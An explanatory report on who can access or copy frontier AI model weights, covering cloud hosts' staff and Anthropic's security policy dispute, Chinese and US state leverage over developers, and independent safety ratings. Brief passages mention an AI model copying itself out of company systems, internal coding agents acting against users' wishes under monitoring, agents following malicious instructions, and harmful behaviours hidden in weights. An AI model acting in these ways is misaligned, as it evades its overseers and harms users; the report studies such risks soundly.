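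Confidential computing is useful only when the developer wants to prevent the cloud host from accessing its model. Microsoft has a contractual right to use OpenAI's models, so some Microsoft employees may be allowed to handle them.

Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has achieved AGI. Its rights to models meant only for internal use or research end at the same time, because the companies count those models as research. They don't count the weights and architecture of other models as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to these for longer. In April 2026 the companies made the licence to models and products non-exclusive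 but kept the 2032 date.

Engineers at Microsoft and Amazon could therefore have the same technical ability to copy a hosted model but different rights to do so. A Microsoft engineer who copied an OpenAI model might be doing authorised work, while an Amazon engineer who copied Claude without permission would be stealing it. Microsoft's rights presumably also apply to models that OpenAI trains in Oracle's data centres, where Microsoft's staff have no operator access.

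The published terms don't specify how OpenAI delivers weights to Microsoft, how many Microsoft employees can use them, or whether OpenAI can inspect the logs. Any count of the people with access to OpenAI's weights would therefore have to include an unknown number at Microsoft.

A host that can't read a model can still cut off its computing power, and encryption doesn't prevent that. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserves the right to take back its computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

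### Is a cloud host's employee an insider?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy because of its cloud partners. The argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams for models under ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.
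2. Anthropic offers Claude in so many Amazon, Google and Microsoft regions that copies of the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access. It might alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine it controlled.
4. A competent team could then extract the weights from the machine. As evidence, Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which recommends protections that most data centres don't have.

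Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker without making an exception for the companies best placed to attack.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the threat was out of scope. Anthropic had amended a footnote in May 2025 to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. The policy defined these as insiders with access, or the ability to request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

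Karnofsky thought that people at a cloud partner could fall under that definition. Habryka objected that ordinary readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that this reading would cover 50 to 100 people, and that including the cloud partners' staff would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

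That reply raised another problem, because a data-centre manager may be able to reach a machine that runs Claude without having permission to see the weights. Karnofsky said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. On that reading, the manager isn't a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion doesn't apply and Anthropic's promise covers the manager. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

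The remaining disagreement was about technology and motive. Another commenter cited Nitro and NCC Group's review, and argued that physical access to a server doesn't let anyone read its data. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking in. TEE.fail, published a few weeks earlier, supports this for some confidential computing systems, but it doesn't show that Nitro can be broken the same way.

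Critics said a company like Microsoft had little motive to steal a model, because theft would be a crime and the company would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case of a large company taking that kind of risk anyway. The critics are probably right that such a theft is unlikely, and Karnofsky's view that Anthropic should worry more about terrorists than about Amazon's executives was reasonable for the models of 2025.

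Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic justified the May 2025 change partly by saying that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. Readers would be unlikely to guess that this phrase also covered some staff at three cloud companies.

### What Anthropic's policy says now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and removed the disputed passage. In the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic no longer lists which attackers its security standard covers, and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders appears only in the record of past changes. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but doesn't mention cloud hosts' staff.

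Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. A gap in cloud security could therefore have had serious consequences for the company. Anthropic now presents its strictest security standards only as recommendations for the whole industry. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

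For AI that can automate AI research, those recommendations call for security at roughly RAND's SL4 and controls that apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic also says developers wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet its own recommendation even if it couldn't stop them from reaching its weights.

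Anthropic is still working on the technical problem. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 it considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, but it chose two other security research projects. One of them produced a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. It could help detect a host that secretly swapped or altered a model, but wouldn't stop the host from copying it.

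In October Anthropic (2026) added goals for securing data centres physically and for securing the platforms its models run on. It said these areas matter more as it builds its own sites and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which a customer rents whole, without the host's usual virtualisation software. The absence of that software removes one way for a host's administrators to reach the weights, but technicians can still open the machines. Anthropic aims to complete most of its planned security improvements by July 2027, but hasn't published the full list.

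## Whether the Chinese state can act through a developer's own staff

A government that wants something from an AI developer can instruct people who already have access, instead of hacking the company or planting a spy. Critics of Chinese AI companies say officials could do this to get an unreleased model or users' data, or to have a model changed. For example, an intelligence officer might ask a manager at DeepSeek for the company's next model, and the manager might tell an engineer to copy it.

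Chinese law gives officials broad grounds for such requests, and a company would struggle to refuse one. But there appears to be no publicly documented case of officials getting an unreleased model from a Chinese developer in this way.

### What Chinese law requires

Critics most often cite Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017), which requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn about that work secret. According to China Justice Observer, a site that explains Chinese law, the agencies that can ask for help include military intelligence, the police and the civilian security service. Anyone who obstructs these agencies risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

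Three other laws add related duties:

- The National Security Law, which DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015) gives in English, requires organisations to provide necessary support to security, police and military bodies.
- The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to police and state security bodies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. China amended this law in 2025, and the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, now puts cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party.
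- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the same bodies need data for those purposes. Officials must follow strict approval procedures, but the law doesn't require them to go to a court. A company that refuses can be liable for a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, which seems to include model weights and chat logs. Officials could therefore use it fairly easily to demand an unreleased model or users' conversations. They would have more trouble finding a clear legal basis for making engineers secretly change a model, although "technical support" might be read to include this.

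Scholars disagree about whether these laws require a company to hand over anything it holds. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the new duties "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw the law as a shift from defending China against spies to helping it spy on others.

The narrower reading relies on the words "in accordance with the law". Article 8 also requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organisations. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun took the narrower view in an opinion that the equipment maker Huawei gave to American regulators in 2018. They argued that no Chinese law lets the agencies force a company to plant back doors in its products. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording of statutes mattered little if nobody could make the Party obey them.

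Clarke is probably right about how hard it would be to refuse. A developer could cite Article 8, but it would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and there is no well-known case of a Chinese court doing that. But his argument is about what officials could get, and doesn't show that they have asked for a model. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* says that the law codified existing practice. If so, officials could already make similar requests before 2017, and a milder Article 7 might not have stopped them.

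Chinese secrecy rules make it hard to learn about any state requests to a developer's staff. The Swedish National China Centre's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) describes a newer category of "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. An engineer who received such a request might not know whether they could mention it to a colleague, let alone a journalist.

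NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that these laws may also compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist intelligence work. Microsoft has many engineers there, and used some of them to maintain American government systems until 2025. Under a rule that grants access by job category, these engineers would have the same access as colleagues in the same jobs in Seattle.

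### Party committees, state shares and registration

Officials have several established channels for dealing with a developer. The table shows which of these journalists, companies or regulators have documented:

| Developer | Party committee | Special management share | Registered chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | 1% of a media subsidiary, reported in 2023 | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes | 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary, since 2021 | Yes |
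| Tencent | Yes | 1% of a media subsidiary, reported in 2023 | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai | Little public information | None reported | Yes |

The Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, so the younger developers probably have one too. Companies must support the organisation's activities. At state-owned companies, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. At private companies it usually has no such formal power, and much of its work is study sessions and contact with local officials. But a party secretary who is also a senior manager could pass on a request without anyone outside the company noticing.

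The most specific allegation about a party committee comes from Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive. In a 2023 court filing in a lawsuit over being dismissed, Yu claimed that committee members had used a special login to view data on TikTok's users in Hong Kong. ByteDance denied the claim, and no court has upheld it.

A special management share is a small stake, usually 1%, that gives a state investor unusual rights. At ByteDance's subsidiary, the investor could appoint one of the three directors. These stakes are in businesses that publish news and video, where the government wants influence over content. They don't show that a state director oversees the teams building ByteDance's Doubao or Alibaba's Qwen models.

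State money also reaches developers through ordinary investment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, said that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power were helping leading developers sustain heavy losses. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*, The Information reported in 2025 that the government had a direct say in who could invest in DeepSeek. An investor with that much influence could probably get a meeting with the chief executive, but owning shares doesn't give anyone access to the machines that hold the weights.

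Registration is the clearest example of officials dealing with models before release. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. If regulators inspect the service, the developer must explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. Officials mainly want to know how the model answers politically sensitive questions, which they can test without the weights. The rules also exempt models that a developer uses only internally, so they don't give officials routine access to research models.

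The same rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and developers train them to avoid banned topics. So the state already openly gets companies to change their models. Outsiders don't know whether it has also ordered secret changes, such as making a model write insecure code for certain users.

People who study Chinese policy disagree about how closely the Party directs these companies. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, says the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing tightens or loosens control over AI depending on how the economy is doing and how confident Beijing is in Chinese technology. Carnegie's account fits the uneven record better, and it implies that a developer's relative freedom in one year is a poor guide to its freedom in the next.

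### How well sourced the reports are

Claims about what officials and companies have actually done vary a great deal in quality:

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's parent company held staff passports, 2025 | Anonymous sources in one outlet, which others repeated | Moderate; unclear who ordered it |
| AI staff need approval to travel, 2026 | Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's reports | Moderate; neither Beijing nor the companies confirmed it |
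| China can impose exit bans to protect its technology | Published government rules | Strong |
| DeepSeek helps the military and gives user data to the state | US officials and a House committee | Weak on the public evidence |
| Alibaba helps the military against American targets | A White House memo, described in the press | Weak; Alibaba denies it |
| The military wants to use Chinese models | Procurement notices | Strong, but doesn't show help from insiders |
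| A military cyber unit visited Z.ai | A House report | Moderate; no account of what they discussed |

### Travel limits on AI staff

In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unconfirmed whether DeepSeek's managers or the government had ordered this. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* later described the same ambiguity at other companies, where staff are sometimes told that the travel restrictions are company policy and sometimes that they are government guidance. The formal reason is that their work may give them access to state or commercial secrets.

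Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that government agencies now required some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (carried in full by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Some engineers had previously needed only to report their trips. Officials reportedly choose people for their individual importance to the country, not only for their seniority or employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

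In September, Bloomberg added that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary by 黃 (2026), it isn't clear how many families this affects.

The new exit rules are much better documented because the government published them. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that they took effect on 15 September and allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how broadly officials apply the rules.

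All of these measures aim to keep secrets inside China. They are evidence that the state controls the movements of some staff, but not that it takes models from their employers. They may even reduce theft, since a foreign recruiter would find it harder to meet an engineer who can't travel. They are relevant to official access only indirectly, in that an engineer whose family needs permission for a holiday has more to lose by refusing a request from the agency that grants it.

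China may also get a stronger legal basis for overseeing model weights. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that officials were discussing whether to make leaking or stealing proprietary AI a national security offence. The rules might cover only future models, and might never take effect. If they did take effect, security agencies would have a reason to ask developers how they store their weights and who can copy them. Companies might then have much better controls against theft, but the state would know whom to approach for a copy.

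However, the state doesn't seem to know everything these companies do. In September the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Officials presumably wouldn't have needed to investigate if they could already learn everything from a party committee or a cooperative manager.

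### Claims that DeepSeek and Alibaba help the military

American officials began accusing DeepSeek of helping the Chinese state soon after it became famous. In April 2025, according to CyberScoop, the House committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". Two months later an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official didn't publish the evidence.

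The US government considered adding DeepSeek to its export blacklist, the Entity List, in 2026. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. Because the reason was diplomatic, outsiders can infer little from the delay about the strength of the evidence.

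In October 2026 the US banned DeepSeek from federal agencies, citing its servers in China and the risk that Beijing could get sensitive data. DeepSeek called this an "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). This objection doesn't settle whether DeepSeek has given officials any data. China's foreign ministry said in 2025 that it never asks companies to collect or store data illegally, but under the laws described above, a demand for data could be legal.

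The accusation against Alibaba is more detailed. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave customer data to the Chinese military and helped it operate against targets in the United States. The memo also claimed that employees had passed on knowledge of unpatched software flaws. The newspaper couldn't verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false.

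There is better evidence that officials expect to learn of such flaws early. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the program's maintainers. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry. This doesn't support the memo's claims about the military. But if a developer used an unreleased model to find flaws, officials could benefit from the results without asking for the model.

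The newest evidence is in the House committees' report of November 2026, which draws on military purchasing notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them:

- In October 2024 the military wanted Z.ai's GLM models for an office network, where it could adapt them.
- In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Qwen.
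- In May it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on a network with no internet access.
- In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These notices are good evidence of what the military wanted to buy. The committees didn't identify a live operation that used DeepSeek, and a supplier could install the public weights without contacting the company. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, found that the Chinese military and its suppliers had very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI too, but this doesn't imply that Meta's staff were helping them.

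The same House report says that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From this the committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Z.ai and the unit had a line of contact. The visits come closer to showing contact with insiders than the purchasing notices do. But the report does not say what the visitors discussed, which could have been an ordinary sale, a request for technical help or something more secret.

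### Why an access policy couldn't settle the question

Suppose a Chinese developer limited copying of its weights to 20 people, required two approvals for each copy and logged every one. An intelligence officer brings a request to the chief executive, who asks one of the 20 to make the copy and a second to approve it. Both use their own accounts and stay within their permissions, so they trigger no alarm, and the log shows an authorised copy. If they follow Article 7, neither tells anyone outside.

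The company could still truthfully say that only authorised staff can read the weights, so even a detailed safety framework wouldn't address this concern. An outside auditor might not help much either, unless the auditor could see why each copy was made and was free to report it.

Good controls would still make some kinds of official access harder. If a local official informally pressed a junior engineer for a favour, a second approver could block the request or at least bring it to senior managers' attention. Limiting access to a few employees would also leave fewer people to press. These controls are least effective against formal requests made through the company's senior management.

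The more reliable protections put information beyond the company's reach, because a developer can't hand over conversations it has deleted or never received. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, so its customers' messages don't have to pass through Alibaba. A developer can't protect an unreleased model this way, because its staff need to work with the weights to train it.

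### What insider access would add when the weights are public

Much of what the Chinese military might want from a developer is already free to download. The latest reported visit to Z.ai came about two months after the company released the weights of GLM-5.2, so the visitors could already download that model. They may not have needed Z.ai to supply a helpful-only version either, because the House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's public weights with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

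Insiders could also supply a model months before its release, or closed models such as ByteDance's main Doubao models. The developer's engineers could adapt a model to a military task better than a buyer working alone. Early access would be most valuable for hacking, where a few months with a better model might let an agency find flaws before defenders had the same tool.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't make user data public. DeepSeek's app sends conversations to servers in China, and those conversations could include company secrets or personal details useful for blackmail. For most foreign users, Chinese officials' access to this data is probably a more immediate concern than the theft of an unreleased model, since officials wouldn't need anyone to copy a huge file.

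Open release could also make tampering more valuable. If an insider hid a harmful behaviour in the weights before release, everyone who downloaded the model would get it, including people who run it on isolated machines. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave. Red Lines cites an American government test in which agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Careless safety training could explain this serious weakness, which isn't evidence that an official ordered anything.

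### What the American government can demand

American officials can make demands of developers too. With a warrant, they can get users' stored conversations, even from a server abroad. The FBI can demand some customer records without a judge's approval and forbid the company to reveal the demand. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies make American service providers help collect foreigners' communications, under procedures that a secret court reviews each year. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

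These demands also pass through approved accounts, so a Microsoft or Meta access policy wouldn't reveal them. The main difference is that American companies can fight the government in independent courts and in public. In 2016 Apple publicly resisted an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked some of the government's measures.

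Courts offer less protection when a case is secret. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. American companies can now publish, in broad ranges, how many national security demands they receive. Chinese developers don't appear to publish any count of demands from China's security agencies.

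## How independent raters score these companies

Three organisations give AI developers scores that outsiders can compare: the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit SaferAI, and a team led by Stanford University. All three work mainly from what companies disclose, so a score reveals little about how well a company controls its insiders. Anthropic's scores are here for scale:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI, December 2025 | SaferAI's score for safeguards alone | Stanford, December 2025 (out of 100) |
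|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 41% | 46 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 20% | 31 |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 18% | 28% | Not rated |
| Amazon | Not rated | 18% | 23% | 39 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 5% | 14 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | Not rated | Not rated | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | Not rated | Not rated | 32 |

None of the three rates Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent.

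### Where the scores come from

The newest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. The indicators cover six domains, including safety frameworks, whistleblowing and the harm a company's products have already done. The institute also sent each company 35 questions. Meta, Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek and, for the first time, xAI did not. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, which is presumably why Microsoft and Amazon are missing.

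SaferAI's method is narrower. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies using only their frameworks, without a questionnaire. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it didn't mention a practice to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results. The overall score is the average of the scores for four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

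SaferAI assesses security under safeguards, where it looks for controls against someone stealing a model or the model copying itself outside the company's systems. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones, so Microsoft's tentative wording on critical-risk models should score lower than a plain commitment would. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its current scores may differ from those in the table.

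Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates openness in general. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using one leading model from each. Amazon and Meta wrote their own transparency reports for the index, while the Stanford team wrote the reports for xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The indicators cover subjects such as training data, risks and environmental impact, so a company could score well while disclosing nothing about which employees can copy its models.

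Two other comparisons are less useful here. METR compares 12 frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but gives no scores. One component it looks for is model weight security, which METR (2025) defined as measures against access by "unauthorized actors". An engineer who is allowed to read the weights and steals them does not clearly fit that definition. AI Lab Watch, which found xAI's 2025 security claim not credible, was last updated in September 2025.

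### How evidence on internal use becomes a grade

The Future of Life Institute's "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions" indicator comes closest of any in these ratings to covering what staff do with unreleased models, but it is mainly about catching AI that misbehaves inside the company. The institute counts only concrete plans, not general statements about monitoring.

The institute's staff first wrote down what they found for each company:

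- OpenAI has an AI system that reads the full conversations of its internal coding agents and flags actions that may break security rules or go against what the user wanted.
- Meta promises to assess the risks of internal use and report on them to authorities where appropriate.
- Z.ai said in the survey that it logs and analyses all internal use.
- For xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the staff found no public plan.

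The experts read this alongside three other indicators: the company's strategy for controlling superhuman AI, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Each expert gave one letter grade for the whole domain, weighting the four indicators however they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

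OpenAI got a D+ in this domain. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got an F, and so did Z.ai, despite its logs. The experts may have been impressed by Z.ai's logs but nothing else, but readers can't tell because the institute doesn't publish grades for single indicators.

The indicator also has little influence on the overall result. If an expert weighted everything equally, it would make up a quarter of one of the six domains, or about 4% of the total.

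Access to weights counts for even less. It is covered by an indicator called "Risk Treatment", along with safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe, and monitoring. In the evidence sheet for the experts, the entry on Google's safeguards gives the RAND security level that Google recommends for each danger threshold. Meta's entry lists refusals, filters and monitoring of users, but omits the company's promise of stricter access controls for the weights of high-risk models. xAI's entry mentions only safety training, system prompts and filters. An expert who relied on the sheet would have had almost no information about insiders when judging Meta or xAI.

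### Whether the raters agree

All three raters score Anthropic well above the companies compared here, and Meta above xAI. They disagree about much of the rest. SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Amazon, while Stanford scores Amazon eight points above Meta. The Future of Life Institute's index places Alibaba above DeepSeek, and Stanford's reverses that order.

The raters disagree most about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only the promises in a framework, and that Meta's framework was more explicit about threats and about monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch also counted work such as safety research, where Google has done far more. Both scores can be fair, but neither is a good measure of which company better protects its weights.

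The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies*, an older rating of the policies companies published for the British government, gave Meta 48% and Google DeepMind 75%. Meta lost many of its points on security. Its scores across these ratings range from 5% to 48%, mostly because the raters measured different things.

SaferAI's score for safeguards alone is probably the most relevant to insider access. It ranks Microsoft first among the four American companies, followed by Amazon, Meta and xAI. This roughly matches the frameworks themselves, since Microsoft's and Amazon's include more about security than xAI's did in 2025. But security is only part of this score too, so Microsoft's lead over Amazon may come from something else.

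When the ratings agree, that is weaker evidence than it looks because they aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind its own assessment. An error in SaferAI's reading of a framework could therefore affect both ratings, although the institute's experts gave their own grades.

The raters have disclosed some possible conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that SaferAI then ranked third. Klyman, who worked on Stanford's index, joined Google after the scores were final and took no further part in the index. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it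 is safe.

### Scores for security are mostly scores for disclosure

The Future of Life Institute says on its website that its experts rate companies on "key safety and security domains". In the full report, it says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely publish this information, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. Those assessments don't measure weight protection, since a company could carefully test whether its model helps hackers and still let every engineer download the weights.

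The institute also assumes that official statements are true, since it can't check them. SaferAI can't check them either, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but then released Grok 4 without a model card.

The raters designed their criteria around practices they think companies should document publicly, so a low score is a fair criticism of the document even if the company does better in private. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that they measure paperwork. They also say that if detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, that is the kind of accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

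The reply works well for governance, because there is no obvious security reason to hide who can overrule a safety decision. SaferAI's governance scores are poor, at 24% for Microsoft, 22% for Amazon, 16% for xAI and 15% for Meta. The reply works less well for access to weights, where some details would help an attacker. A company that sensibly gave a regulator its full list of controls and published only a summary could lose points.

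SaferAI's ratings also leave out incidents, because SaferAI reads only the companies' frameworks. Microsoft's 28% for safeguards therefore doesn't reflect its stolen signing key or its digital escorts. The Future of Life Institute does count incidents, but its indicator covers harm from a company's AI products. The cases its experts mentioned included lawsuits over suicides and sexualised images that Grok made of real people. xAI's leaked keys, which had no known victims, don't fit easily under that indicator.

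The scores are still useful. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best practice in each of the 12 frameworks would score 51%, while the median company scored 18%. So when a company says a stronger commitment is impractical, a competitor has often already made it.

### Chinese developers, open weights and companies that don't reply

SaferAI doesn't rate DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai because they haven't published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute does rate them, and gives them a little credit for signing China's AI Safety Commitments. One of its experts called those pledges generic.

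The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that its approach may be unfair to Chinese companies, noting that self-governance and voluntary disclosure are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. It has since added summaries of the relevant Chinese laws and standards to the experts' evidence, and cites Chinese-language documents. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

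These changes help the experts understand why a Chinese company has published so little, but they can't supply the missing information. The experts sometimes treat such gaps differently. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. That absence is weak evidence because such reports seldom become public in China.

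The Stanford team avoids part of this problem by writing reports for companies that don't submit one. That seems to work fairly well, since DeepSeek scored 32 with a report the team wrote and Meta scored 31 with its own.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't earn a company a high score for transparency. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives an average score of 40. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which Stanford rated on open-weight models, all scored below that. Anyone can inspect the numbers that make up these models, but the companies still say little about how they built them. Open release can lower a company's score in the Future of Life Institute's index, because one indicator covers whether the company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning. No rating accounts for a company having less reason to guard weights it has already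 released.

The institute counts answering its survey as one of its indicators, but answering adds little to a company's score. Z.ai, which gave some of the most specific answers on internal use of any developer compared here, scored 0.88, while Alibaba, which didn't reply, scored 0.87. If the institute wants companies to describe their internal controls, it could start by grading those answers separately. It could also ask how many people can copy the weights.

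The companies have said little publicly about the ratings. When Reuters asked xAI about the institute's previous edition, it received an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all received a D in December, so a company could change places without much change in its score.

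Two documents probably explain Meta's rise. The first is version 2 of its framework, published in April 2026. The experts raised Meta's grade for frameworks from the D+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C-, praising its analysis of threats. The second is its response to the survey, which Meta had not answered for the winter edition, according to AllMind's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*.

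But version 2 also dropped Meta's limits on who could access its most dangerous models. Meta's public commitments on insider access became vaguer while its grade went up. The experts did object to another change, Meta's weakening of its promise to stop developing a model that becomes too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that retreat, which also involved Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

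SaferAI's 21% score for Meta applies to the company's earlier framework, which still had the access limits. Its scores for Microsoft and Amazon are less outdated, because Microsoft barely changed its security section in 2026 and Amazon's framework has not changed.

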